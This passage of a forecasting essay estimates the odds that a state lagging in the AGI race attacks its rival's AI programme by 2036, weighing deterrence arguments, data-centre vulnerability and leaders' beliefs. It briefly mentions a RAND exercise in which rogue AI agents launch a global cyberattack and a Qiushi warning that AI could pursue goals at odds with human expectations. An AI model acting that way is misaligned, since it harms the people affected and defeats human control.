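A rival that relies on released models can therefore miss a lead. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimates the gap in early 2026 at under two months based on released models, but about six months if Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February, is counted. This is one person's rough estimate, but it shows how the same evidence can support both figures. The second step can't happen while the lead goes unnoticed. If a spy or a leak then reveals it, the lagging state has less time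 to respond than if it had had steady information.

Secrecy can also make a rival believe in a lead that does not exist. Delaney gives the example of the Soviet Union, which is said to have flown the same fighter planes over its military parades more than once so that foreign observers would overcount them. AI companies could create a similar impression without trying. According to MeriTalk, the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Most data centres do not train advanced AI, but an anxious analyst who cannot see inside them might assume that they do.

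### The second step, given the first

The estimator needs the probability that one state looks clearly ahead *given that AGI already looks near*, but today's evidence comes from a world in which Beijing may not yet think AGI is near. If Beijing came to think so, it would devote more spies and analysts to American AI. Whether this would make the second step more likely depends on how often there is a real lead to find.

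In a made-up example, a government paying today's level of attention notices a real lead 50% of the time and imagines one 20% of the time when none exists. When it watches more closely, these rates become 80% and 10%.

| Chance that a clear lead really exists | One state looks ahead, today's attention | One state looks ahead, closer attention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 45% |
| 10% | 23% | 17% |

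If real leads are common, closer attention mostly uncovers them and the probability goes up. If they are rare, it mostly dispels false fears and the probability goes down. (With these figures the two effects cancel out when the chance of a real lead is 25%.)

The chance of a real lead would change too. Washington might tighten chip controls further, and American companies might keep their best models private for longer, which would also make a lead harder to notice. Attempts at theft would increase. If AI had sped up research, a lead of the same number of months would represent more progress.

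### Illustrative ranges

A reasonable illustrative range for the probability of the first step by the end of 2036 is 60% to 80%. The range for the second step, given the first, is wider, perhaps 20% to 55%. Both ranges are based on the invented figures above, with some allowance for tighter chip controls, and no forecaster has defended either. Multiplying them gives a 12% to 44% probability that both steps occur.

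The first range should move up if Chinese planning documents start to include dates for AGI, or if Beijing shifts money from spreading AI through the economy to a single AGI project. It should move down if 2029 ends without anything Hassabis would accept as AGI, since governments would then have good reason to ignore the next forecast.

The second range should rise if Moonshot's next major release does take a year, or if a leak reveals that an American company has been holding back a far stronger model. There would be strong reason to lower it if a Chinese model matched the best American models in the British and American governments' hacking tests, or if there were proof that China had stolen the weights of a leading model.

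## Judging whether the lagging state would think the lead decisive

The third step is to judge whether the lagging state's leaders would think the lead decisive, given that they expect AGI within five years and expect to reach it at least a year after their rival. This step depends only on what they would believe, but whether a decisive advantage is possible is evidence about that belief. Governments employ people to work out what new weapons can do, and if a decisive advantage is out of reach, some of those people will probably notice.

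### The case for a decisive lead

People who think even a short lead could be decisive usually argue that AI will take over AI research and turn a small gap in capability into a large one. American developers had a lead of roughly eight months in 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability doubles every 12 months on some scale. A state that is eight months ahead is then 1.6 times as capable as its rival. Now suppose its AI becomes good enough to automate research, and its capability starts doubling every two months. The rival needs eight months to reach the same point, and in that time the leading state doubles its capability four times. It is then 16 times as capable as its rival, although its lead is still eight months.

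Nobody knows how much military advantage a 16-fold gap would give in a war. Delaney suggests three ways a state that alone had superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage: it could outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent and deploy "wonder weapons", or undermine its rivals' second-strike forces (the nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate). Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues lists similar claims by AGI enthusiasts and adds two more: a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack, and propaganda that could reprogram a rival's politics.

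With explosive growth of 30% a year, an economy would after a decade be about ten times as large as one that started out equal and grew by 3% a year. But a poor country can still resist a rich one if it can destroy its attacker's cities. Against China or the United States, then, growth and new weapons would be decisive only if they also helped to defeat the rival's nuclear forces (or made its leaders unable or unwilling to use them). Delaney's three routes are therefore less independent than they look, and most of the argument depends on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

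### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues that it almost certainly could not. He compares some writing on AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no one can discuss what to do about it, so Fearon starts with things it could not do, such as predict a coin toss in a closed room. A general who chooses a line of attack by tossing coins can therefore prevent even a superintelligent opponent from predicting it, at least until the order goes out.

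To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's weapons first or stop them from arriving. A disarming first strike means finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. In a hypothetical attack on 200 targets, with a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. Even at 99.9% per target, there is almost a one in five chance that something survives. Fearon's deeper objection is that the attacker couldn't know the real probability, since nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys to make the targets harder to find.

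Even a very good missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get large quantities past determined border forces, and asks why a desperate nuclear state could not do the same with small bombs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

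A brilliant design for a new weapon, such as a drone swarm, also needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people whose interests conflict, and an army then has to learn to use the weapon. The political scientist Weisiger notes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that each side in the war in Ukraine quickly finds counters to the other's innovations, including plain netting against drones. Firepower is so intense that any system giving one side an edge would soon be destroyed and need replacing, so the rate of resupply would limit even an army run by AGI.

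Finally, Fearon argues that economic size matters much less between nuclear powers. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it far too dangerous. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a clash between great powers. Fearon compares a clash between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

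### Testing both sides

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time. A state can't hide bombs in foreign ports or rebuild its command system in a week, and it has to notice the danger first. But the leading state also needs time, for the reason Fearon gives about factories and armies. Mueller assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. If so, a rival one year behind would have its own AGI long before the leading state finished rearming. Fearon's argument therefore looks strong for a lead of a year or two, but it would be weaker if AI sped up manufacturing and military training as much as it sped up research.

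The calculation with 200 targets also assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If the same software controlled all of a country's missiles, a single flaw in it could leave an attacker with one task instead of 200. Fearon responds that states can keep nuclear systems off outside networks and use codes printed on paper, and that disabled communications can be repaired, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. That seems right for states that take these precautions, but Fearon thinks states should take them much more rigorously than they do now, which suggests that some weaknesses remain.

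Fearon says little about two possible AGI capabilities. To the suggestion that AGI might detect every smuggled bomb, Fearon replies only, "That would really be something." Fearon offers no countermeasure to an AGI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's top five problems. These responses are mostly fair, but they still leave a small probability for capabilities that nobody has thought of, and an estimator shouldn't round that down to zero.

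Fearon also allows that AGI could bring gains short of a decisive advantage, such as helping one nuclear power take territory that matters less to the other. In the most obvious case, Taiwan, Chinese leaders might come to believe that an American lead in AI would settle the island's future for good, while remaining confident that nobody could invade China. That would give them a motive for preventive war that the third step, as worded, doesn't cover. An estimator who thinks this likely should add it as a separate route to war.

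The published estimates differ as widely as the arguments. For a country that alone developed superintelligence, Delaney's estimate is above 50%, while the commenter on the same post puts it below 10%. The commenter's main reason, which is close to Fearon's, is that almost none of the proposed capabilities would reliably eliminate a second strike. The commenter also argued that it would be very hard for AI to surpass the best human hackers, which now looks doubtful. By September 2026, China's minister of state security was citing two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale.

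Delaney's 50% and the commenter's 10% both assume that one state has sole possession of superintelligence, but the second step supplies only a year's lead in AGI, so neither estimate can be used in the chain unadjusted. If half of such leads turned into sole possession for long enough to matter (a guess), the estimates would fall to 25% and 5%. Given Fearon's arguments, something near the lower figure looks more reasonable for a rival with well-protected nuclear forces, though neither Delaney nor the commenter shows how they reached their number.

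### What Beijing seems to believe

The lagging government could overestimate or underestimate how decisive its rival's lead is. Weisiger concludes that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about it, so the danger depends on whether they believe those claims. The officers who run a country's nuclear forces are better placed than most to resist them, because they know where the weapons are and how well they are hidden. But these officers also have a professional interest in asking for more weapons, which could lead them to overstate the threat, and they could underestimate it if their forces have a flaw they don't know about.

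Much of the evidence on Chinese views concerns whether AGI is coming at all. The Wire China reports that most of the influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably inadequate. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the possibility that language models are the wrong path to general AI and that other countries will find a better one. These doubts should not lower the estimate for the third step, because the estimator has already counted them. The third step assumes that Beijing thinks AGI is near and the United States is ahead, and leaders who think so have presumably stopped believing that American companies are on a dead-end path. The estimate for this step should include only doubts that leaders would still hold after changing their minds.

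There is also a dispute about what China is aiming for. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean something more mundane, like general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents both readings in a debate between an imagined believer and sceptic. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the believer's side and quotes the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. His statement is weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks, since his company sells AI. Even a government that badly wants AGI may want it for factories and hospitals, without expecting whoever gets it first to become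 unbeatable.

Statements about AI and power are more useful. The most relevant one from 2026 is an article that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, lists six risks, starting with threats to political security, such as faked videos and rumours, and ending with the effect on warfare. On warfare, Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

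Holding the initiative is a serious advantage, but it falls far short of leaving an enemy permanently defenceless. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, reads the article as a sign that the Party mainly fears losing political control at home. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds the same emphasis on control and on using AI throughout the economy, and contrasts it with an American belief that the first country to reach superintelligence "wins everything". But he also thinks both governments agree that the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades militarily and economically. If that is right, Chinese leaders already hold a weaker version of the belief that the third step requires.

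President Xi Jinping's remarks are ambiguous. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. He also warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect the phrase to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. A leader who thinks in those terms could be quick to see an American lead as a threat to the nation. But the official message was about helping poorer countries, so the phrase is weak evidence that Xi thinks this way.

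The strongest sign of a change came in mid-November, when an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but notes that some may read it as only the journal's own opinion. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), a short piece on the journal's website, repeated the warning later that month. Everyone shares this danger, so it would matter more for a chain about loss of control, but an intelligence explosion could also turn an eight-month lead into a huge one. Officials who accept that it could happen are closer to thinking an American lead decisive than officials who have never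 considered it.

Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on the journal's website the same day as the short piece, suggests that China's leaders don't yet think the lead is decisive. It proposes building trust gradually, starting with uncontroversial subjects like climate warnings and disaster relief. Leaders who thought they would be permanently defenceless within a few years would probably want to move faster. But they might also hide their alarm, so calm public statements should lower the estimate only a little.

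### Following fast

Chinese leaders could believe that AGI will transform military power and still be content to come second. Mueller describes this "fast follower" strategy in the chapter for Kreps and colleagues. China would let American companies do the expensive early work, learn from them by spying and other means, and then use the technology more effectively. An attack on American AI would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Beijing might doubt whether Washington could control and use a private company's AGI.

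There are reasons to think the strategy would appeal. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and VandeHei cites a forecast that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on the state of AI, Zhou (2026) cites recent models from Moonshot and two other Chinese companies as evidence that the gap at the frontier is still narrowing.

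Whether following works depends on how the lead compares with the time needed to put AGI to use. In a made-up example, the United States gets AGI first and takes 48 months to build it into its economy and armed forces. China gets AGI 12 months later but needs only 30 months to build it in, so it finishes after 42 months, half a year ahead. If automated research stretched the American lead to 24 months, China would finish half a year behind. A fast follower can therefore stay calm about a steady lead but become alarmed when the lead starts to grow. Following would also be harder if American companies stopped releasing their best models, because there would be less to copy.

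This affects the third step, because leaders who expect to catch up in time don't consider the lead decisive. It may be the best reason to keep the probability low for China, but it could disappear within months.

### If the United States were behind

American officials already talk as though a Chinese lead in AI would be decisive. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He added that America's huge defence budget would not protect the country, according to iFeng's *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026). A lead that defence spending could not counter comes very close to the definition of a decisive advantage. The headline of Quaggin's *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026) reflects a similar mood in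 Congress in June.

Some of this is salesmanship. Bessent was speaking while communities across the United States were resisting new data centres, and the threat of a Chinese victory is a convenient argument for building them. Even so, the probability of the third step should be higher when the United States is the lagging state. Suppose China is the lagging state in 90% of the cases that reach this step and the United States in the other 10%. If China has a 20% chance of thinking the lead decisive and the United States has a 60% chance, the combined probability is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%, or 24%.

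Chinese officials can hear these speeches too. If an American cabinet member says that no defence budget can save a country that falls behind in AI, a planner in Beijing may wonder whether that is true of China. Other contacts between the governments could calm such fears. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. After they met again in November, Trump said that they would create "joint guardrails". Both leaders are evidently paying attention to AI, but we can tell little from the talks about whether Xi thinks an American lead would be decisive.

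### How strong the belief has to be

"The lagging state thinks the lead will prove decisive" could mean that a colonel is worried or that the head of state has reorganised the government around the danger. The probability depends heavily on which the estimator means. The figures below are invented and assume that the first two steps have happened.

| What the third step requires | Chance that it happens | Chance of an attack if it does |
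|---|---|---|
| Some officials worry that the lead will be decisive | 95% | 0.53% |
| The armed forces make plans on that assumption | 50% | 1% |
| The top leader thinks it more likely than not | 20% | 2.5% |
| The top leader acts on it | 10% | 5% |

Every row gives the same chance of an attack, about 0.5%, because a stricter standard for the belief makes it rarer but makes an attack by those who hold it more likely. An estimator can use any row, but both probabilities have to come from that row. Someone might put the chance that officials in Beijing worry at 95%, then put the chance of an attack at 5% because they are picturing a leader already convinced of the danger. Multiplying the two gives almost 5%, which is nearly ten times too high.

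"Acts on it" also has to mean something short of force, such as a crash AGI programme or a wider dispersal of nuclear weapons, because otherwise the third step would already include the fifth. Satellites might spot dispersal, whereas nobody outside the leader's circle can observe a private opinion. Dispersal would also make the feared outcome less likely, since better-hidden weapons are harder to destroy.

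"More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for the chain, but a leader might think a 30% chance of permanent defencelessness enough to justify desperate measures, and this standard would exclude that leader. An estimator who expects such leaders can lower the standard to "a serious chance" and raise the probability accordingly, but leaders who meet only the lower standard would on average be less willing to attack.

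If China is the lagging state and the standard is "more likely than not", an illustrative range for the third step is 10% to 35%. The low end reflects China's nuclear forces and the appeal of quickly copying the leader's advances. The high end allows for how much Chinese opinion would already have had to change for the first two steps to happen. Multiplying by the earlier range of 12% to 44% gives a probability of roughly 1% to 15% that all three steps occur by the end of 2036.

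## Judging whether force could stop a rival's AI programme

Leaders who think a rival's lead in AI will leave them defenceless may still have no attack worth making. The fourth step of the chain is that the lagging state has military options. To be useful in an estimate, this has to mean that the lagging state's leaders believe some attack would delay the leading state's programme long enough to matter. "Believe" can again mean that they think it more likely than not. Merely having missiles and hackers is too weak a test, because China and the United States both have them.

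### How long a delay would matter

In the worked figures so far, the lagging state expects to reach AGI at least a year after its rival. If the gap is exactly 12 months, an attack that delays the rival by six months halves it, and one that delays the rival by 18 months puts the attacker six months ahead. Any delay to the attacker's own programme reduces this gain. If retaliation set that programme back by four months, a six-month delay to the rival would narrow the gap by only two months.

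Leaders might also want those months for something other than winning the race, such as protecting their nuclear forces or negotiating a treaty. Less than about six months probably wouldn't help with either.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much damage this would require. Suppose progress is proportional to the computing capacity a programme can use for training. If an attack destroys a fraction f of that capacity and replacing it takes R months, the programme loses about f × R months of progress. With invented figures, destroying 40% of capacity that takes ten months to replace would delay the programme by four months. If the rival makes up half the loss by switching computers from serving customers to training, the delay drops to two months. The model is crude, since researchers could keep improving their algorithms on less hardware, while a training run that needs a whole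 cluster might stop altogether.

### Four kinds of attack

In the chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses that preventive attacks differ in how extreme they are and in how clearly the victim can tell who was responsible. By those measures, the main types compare roughly as follows.

| Type of attack | Can the victim tell who did it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Often slowly, sometimes never | Fairly low, but rises with the damage |
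| Covert sabotage | Perhaps not, if it looks like an accident | Fairly low until someone exposes it |
| Conventional strike | Almost at once | High |
| Nuclear use | Almost at once | Extreme |

Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may achieve less. A government that wants to delay a rival's programme for a long time and deny responsibility may therefore have no option that does both.

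Secrecy can also make the victim's response harder to predict. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A state could therefore suffer retaliation for sabotage it had nothing to do with.

It is easier to treat nuclear use as a separate route to war than to include it in the fourth step. China could certainly destroy American data centres with nuclear weapons, so counting them makes the fourth step almost certain, and the estimator must then lower the probability that leaders choose force. Suppose China has a good non-nuclear option in 40% of cases and would take it 5% of the time. In another 55% it has only a nuclear option, which it would take 0.1% of the time. The chance of an attack is 0.4 × 5% + 0.55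 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. Applying the 5% to all 95% of cases would give 4.75%, more than twice as much.

An attack still counts as an option even if it would be reckless. An estimator who excludes conventional strikes because they could start a general war, and then lowers the probability that leaders choose force for the same reason, counts the danger of escalation twice.

### Are AI programmes easy to sabotage?

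Hendrycks and colleagues think AI programmes are vulnerable to attack, and base their theory of deterrence on that view. Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he restates objections he first raised with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. One is that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

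An attack can set an AI programme back by months even if most of its buildings survive, whereas a single surviving submarine can ruin a first strike against nuclear forces. Whether an attack could cause a six-month delay depends on how many sites train the best models. Training can take more than 100,000 specialised chips in densely packed clusters, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, and a single run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city, which few sites can supply. However, Mazarr expects computing power to come increasingly from linked systems of chips, and progress to depend on more varied methods, so the number of important sites could grow.

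Destroying the hardware would also leave the finished model intact. Its weights are a file that a developer can store in many places at little cost. If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 35% for ten copies and 12% for twenty. A surviving copy does not replace the lost chips, so an attack could still delay training of the next model. But the copies make a lasting halt very unlikely, especially as the researchers would still know how they built the last model.

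Mazarr also argues that superintelligence would emerge through many small advances, leaving no obvious moment to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. The first three steps of the estimate already cover much of the doubt about whether leaders would recognise the danger. But leaders who did recognise it might still not know which sites mattered most or, afterwards, whether the attack had worked.

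Poor intelligence could even make an attack more likely. Mazarr fears that each side would study the other so obsessively that it could easily misread what it saw. Leaders can also misjudge how much sabotage would achieve. If a briefing convinces them that a cyberattack would delay the rival by a year, the fourth step has happened, even if the real delay would be a week.

Force may also stop working if a state waits too long. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. But a state that attacked years before AGI would give its rival plenty of time to rebuild. If both points are right, an attack would be useful only during a short period, and leaders who understand this have a reason to hurry.

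Mazarr's objections are strong against the claim that sabotage could reliably prevent superintelligence, which a theory of deterrence needs. They are weaker against the claim that sabotage could delay it by six months. Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems, which would be less urgent if those systems were already so hard to attack.

### What happened in the Gulf

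The 2026 war with Iran provided some evidence on how data centres stand up to attack. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel started the war, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and fighting the fires did further damage, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, seems to have been damaged when a drone hit nearby. The Intercept (2026) describes the Iranian strikes as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, report that American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

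The Iranian strikes disrupted apps and banking services, and Amazon urged customers to move their work to its data centres in other regions, as Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* recounts. In early May, Arnold's *About Those Data Centers* (2026) quoted news reports that Amazon faced months of repairs and had stopped billing its cloud customers in the Middle East.

The damage from a few drones took more than two months to repair, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that data centres are fragile. But Amazon's advice to customers supports their critics, because it depended on other sites being able to take over the work. In the simple model, even if repairs took a year, an attack would have to remove half of a programme's training capacity to delay it by six months. Damaging three sites would fall far short of that in a country with thousands of data centres, unless those three did most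 of the training.

The comparison with an AI programme is also loose. The strikes hit cloud data centres, which serve many customers with separate jobs. A training run that fills a giant cluster would be harder to move. Iran was also attacking buildings in small neighbouring countries, which is much easier than reaching targets deep inside China or the United States. Since Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, the strikes are no evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

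### Planning for strikes on China

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, makes nine recommendations, one of which is that the United States hold a "scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, wants officials to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes.

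Stokes imagines that the United States has fallen behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the suggestion that a lagging state could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also observes that conventional weapons can destroy data centres, but the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes's warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

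Some of the press coverage was blunter. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is fair, since Stokes did want the government to consider strikes. But the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents a planning exercise as an instruction. An estimator who read only that headline might think a former official had called for war, and raise the probability of the fifth step for no good reason.

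The report's evidence on the fourth step is that Stokes, a specialist with government experience, thinks American strikes on Chinese data centres are physically possible. Mazarr's objection could still hold, because destroying hundreds of data centres is very different from destroying one. Even successful strikes might not delay China for long. At an online event in September, Stokes said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes, so Stokes evidently did not think they had already done so.

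The reaction in China illustrates the risk of escalation. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state newspaper *Global Times*, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！*. Hu does not decide Chinese policy, and threats are easy to make, but an American planner could hardly assume that China would treat a strike on its territory as minor.

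### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller's chapter is mainly about how to avert such attacks. It groups the methods into protecting, threatening and reassuring, which affect different steps of the chain.

Protection means active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. It mainly makes the fourth step less likely, as does Frelinger and Mueller's resilience proposal, which borrows from measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. But an attacker can pick the weakest point, so protecting most of a programme may achieve little. Mueller also warns that if an attack has almost no downside for the attacker, leaders may try it even when they expect it to fail. The "more likely than not" standard excludes such attacks, which has little effect on an estimate of war but a large effect on an estimate of any preventive attack, however small.

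Protection can also affect the second step. Extra security and duplicated facilities make a programme less efficient, so a leading state that invests in them may lose some of its lead. Mueller also counts attacks on the lagging state's offensive capabilities as a kind of protection. These might take away that state's options, but they could also start a major war with the leading state as the attacker.

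Threats of retaliation affect the fifth step by making leaders less willing to order an attack, but they do not change what the attack would do to the programme. They work best when the victim can identify the attacker, and Mueller thinks an attacker that expects to stay hidden would be very hard to deter. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI programme might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race could welcome damage to both programmes. Better methods of tracing attacks would help, and Mueller sees no drawback to them.

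Reassurance can lower the probability of the third step or the fifth. Mueller advises American officials not to oversell the military potential of AGI, which could keep Beijing from concluding that the lead is decisive. Joint research or trade in AI would instead give Chinese leaders something to lose by attacking. (Mueller recommends benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, since either could break a promise later.)

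However, reassurance can make the fourth step more likely. Sharing technology and being open about its development tend to make a rival better at attacking, and one proposal is to leave AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose. If an agreement on openness raised the probability of the fourth step from 40% to 50% and lowered that of the fifth from 5% to 3%, their product would fall from 2% to 1.5%. If the fifth fell only to 4.5%, the product would rise to 2.25% and the agreement would increase the danger.

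### Six months or for good

If China is the lagging state, an illustrative range for the fourth step is 25% to 55%. This counts any non-nuclear attack that Chinese leaders think would delay the American programme by at least six months. The low end reflects the size and diversity of the American AI industry, which Mueller thinks already make it difficult to attack effectively. The high end allows for the concentration of training in a few huge clusters, the slow repairs in the Gulf, and the possibility that Chinese leaders would overrate their hackers. The range should probably be higher for an American attack on China, because China has less than a tenth as many data centres.

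These figures assume that the first three steps have happened. By then Beijing would presumably have put far more effort into finding ways to interfere with American AI. American companies might also have noticed and tightened their security. The range is wide partly because it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

For a lasting halt, meaning that the United States could not resume a competitive programme for many years, 1% to 5% seems more reasonable. China would have to deal with every copy of the best models and the people who built them, and then keep destroying new hardware as fast as American companies installed it. Multiplying each range by the earlier 1% to 15% for the first three steps gives these results:

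| What leaders must believe an attack would achieve | Fourth step, given the first three | All four steps by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of at least six months | 25% to 55% | 0.3% to 8% |
| A lasting halt | 1% to 5% | 0.01% to 0.8% |

The stricter standard makes the result at least ten times smaller, but the estimator would then have to raise the probability of an attack, as with the standards of belief in the third step. The six-month standard is better for this chain because it includes any leaders who would go to war for a delay of a year or two, whom the stricter standard leaves out.

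## Judging whether leaders would choose to attack

Even after the first four steps have happened, the lagging state's leaders may decide that attacking would be worse than accepting the risks of facing a stronger rival.

### A rule for the decision

A simple rule weighs what an attack would save against what it would cost. Leaders attack if

b × s × L > C

where b is the probability they give to the lead being decisive, s is the chance that force works, L is the loss they would avoid if it did, and C is the cost of attacking, including the risk of escalation. An attack "works" here if it averts the loss. That is harder than causing a six-month delay, so s can be below a half even after the fourth step has happened.

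As an invented example, suppose L is 100, C is 15 and b is 0.5. If s is 0.4, the left side is 20 and the leaders attack. If s is 0.25, the left side is 12.5 and they hold back. The decision changes at s = 0.3, and I doubt any adviser could tell a 25% chance of success from a 40% one for an operation nobody has ever tried.

The cost, C, is just as hard to estimate. If leaders regard nuclear war as twice as bad as permanent defencelessness (200 on this scale) and ignore every other cost, a C of 15 corresponds to a 7.5% chance of nuclear war. The leaders who attacked in the first case would hold back if they thought the chance was above 10%. C also varies with the kind of attack. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, which would make C low for them.

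The rule gives a yes or a no, while the chain needs a probability. An estimator can get one by listing the values that leaders might plausibly hold and counting how many combinations lead to an attack. Let b be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, let s be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and let C be 15, 40 or 80, with all 27 combinations equally likely. Leaders attack in nine of them, or 33%. If b is always 0.9, the figure rises to 44%. If every cost doubles, it falls to 11%. In this example, once leaders already think the lead is probably decisive, the cost of war matters more than any further increase in their alarm. (The values of b and s also bear on the third and fourth steps, so this probability isn't independent of those.)

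Leaders don't do this arithmetic. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues includes hubris, hatred and confusion among the motives that could interest them in using force, and a leader who overrates the armed forces will in effect use too high a value for s. AI could also make commanders less sure of themselves. In the same volume, Fearon points out that a commander who can't tell whether an enemy has hacked the army's systems will have less confidence in any complex operation. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides have the problem.

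### Attacking on suspicion

In Fearon's 1995 model, neither state chooses the shift in power, and both expect it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the two stay at peace. A state won't start a build-up that it knows would provoke a war, and if the rival would find war worse than the build-up, it lets the build-up go ahead.

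A state that can hide what it is doing may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with the finished result. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a secret program exists.

A simpler version of the argument replaces b in the same rule with q, the chance that the other state is secretly building a decisive weapon. If s is 0.4, L is 100 and C is 15, leaders attack when q is above 0.375. The other state can work out this threshold too. If it built more often, leaders would always attack and building would be pointless, but if it built less often, they would never attack and it could safely build more. The only stable outcome is q = 0.375, with leaders attacking some of the time. 62.5% of the attacks then hit a state that was not building the weapon.

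Better weapons make preventive attacks more likely to hit states that aren't arming. If s rises to 0.8, an attack is worthwhile at a suspicion of only 19%, and 81% of attacks at that threshold hit such a state. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion with their full model, and give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

AI fits this model quite well, since satellites can find a data centre but can't show which algorithms it is running. But the comparison with Iraq doesn't hold for the cost of attacking. If C were 60 and s were still 0.4, an attack would not be justified even with complete certainty, because it would save only 40. C could easily be that high for an attack on a nuclear-armed rival, and then hiding the programme would make no difference to the decision.

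### Waiting for better evidence

Leaders may also be unsure how large a shift in power will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities and keep updating their estimates. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but models that ignore the uncertainty predict too many.

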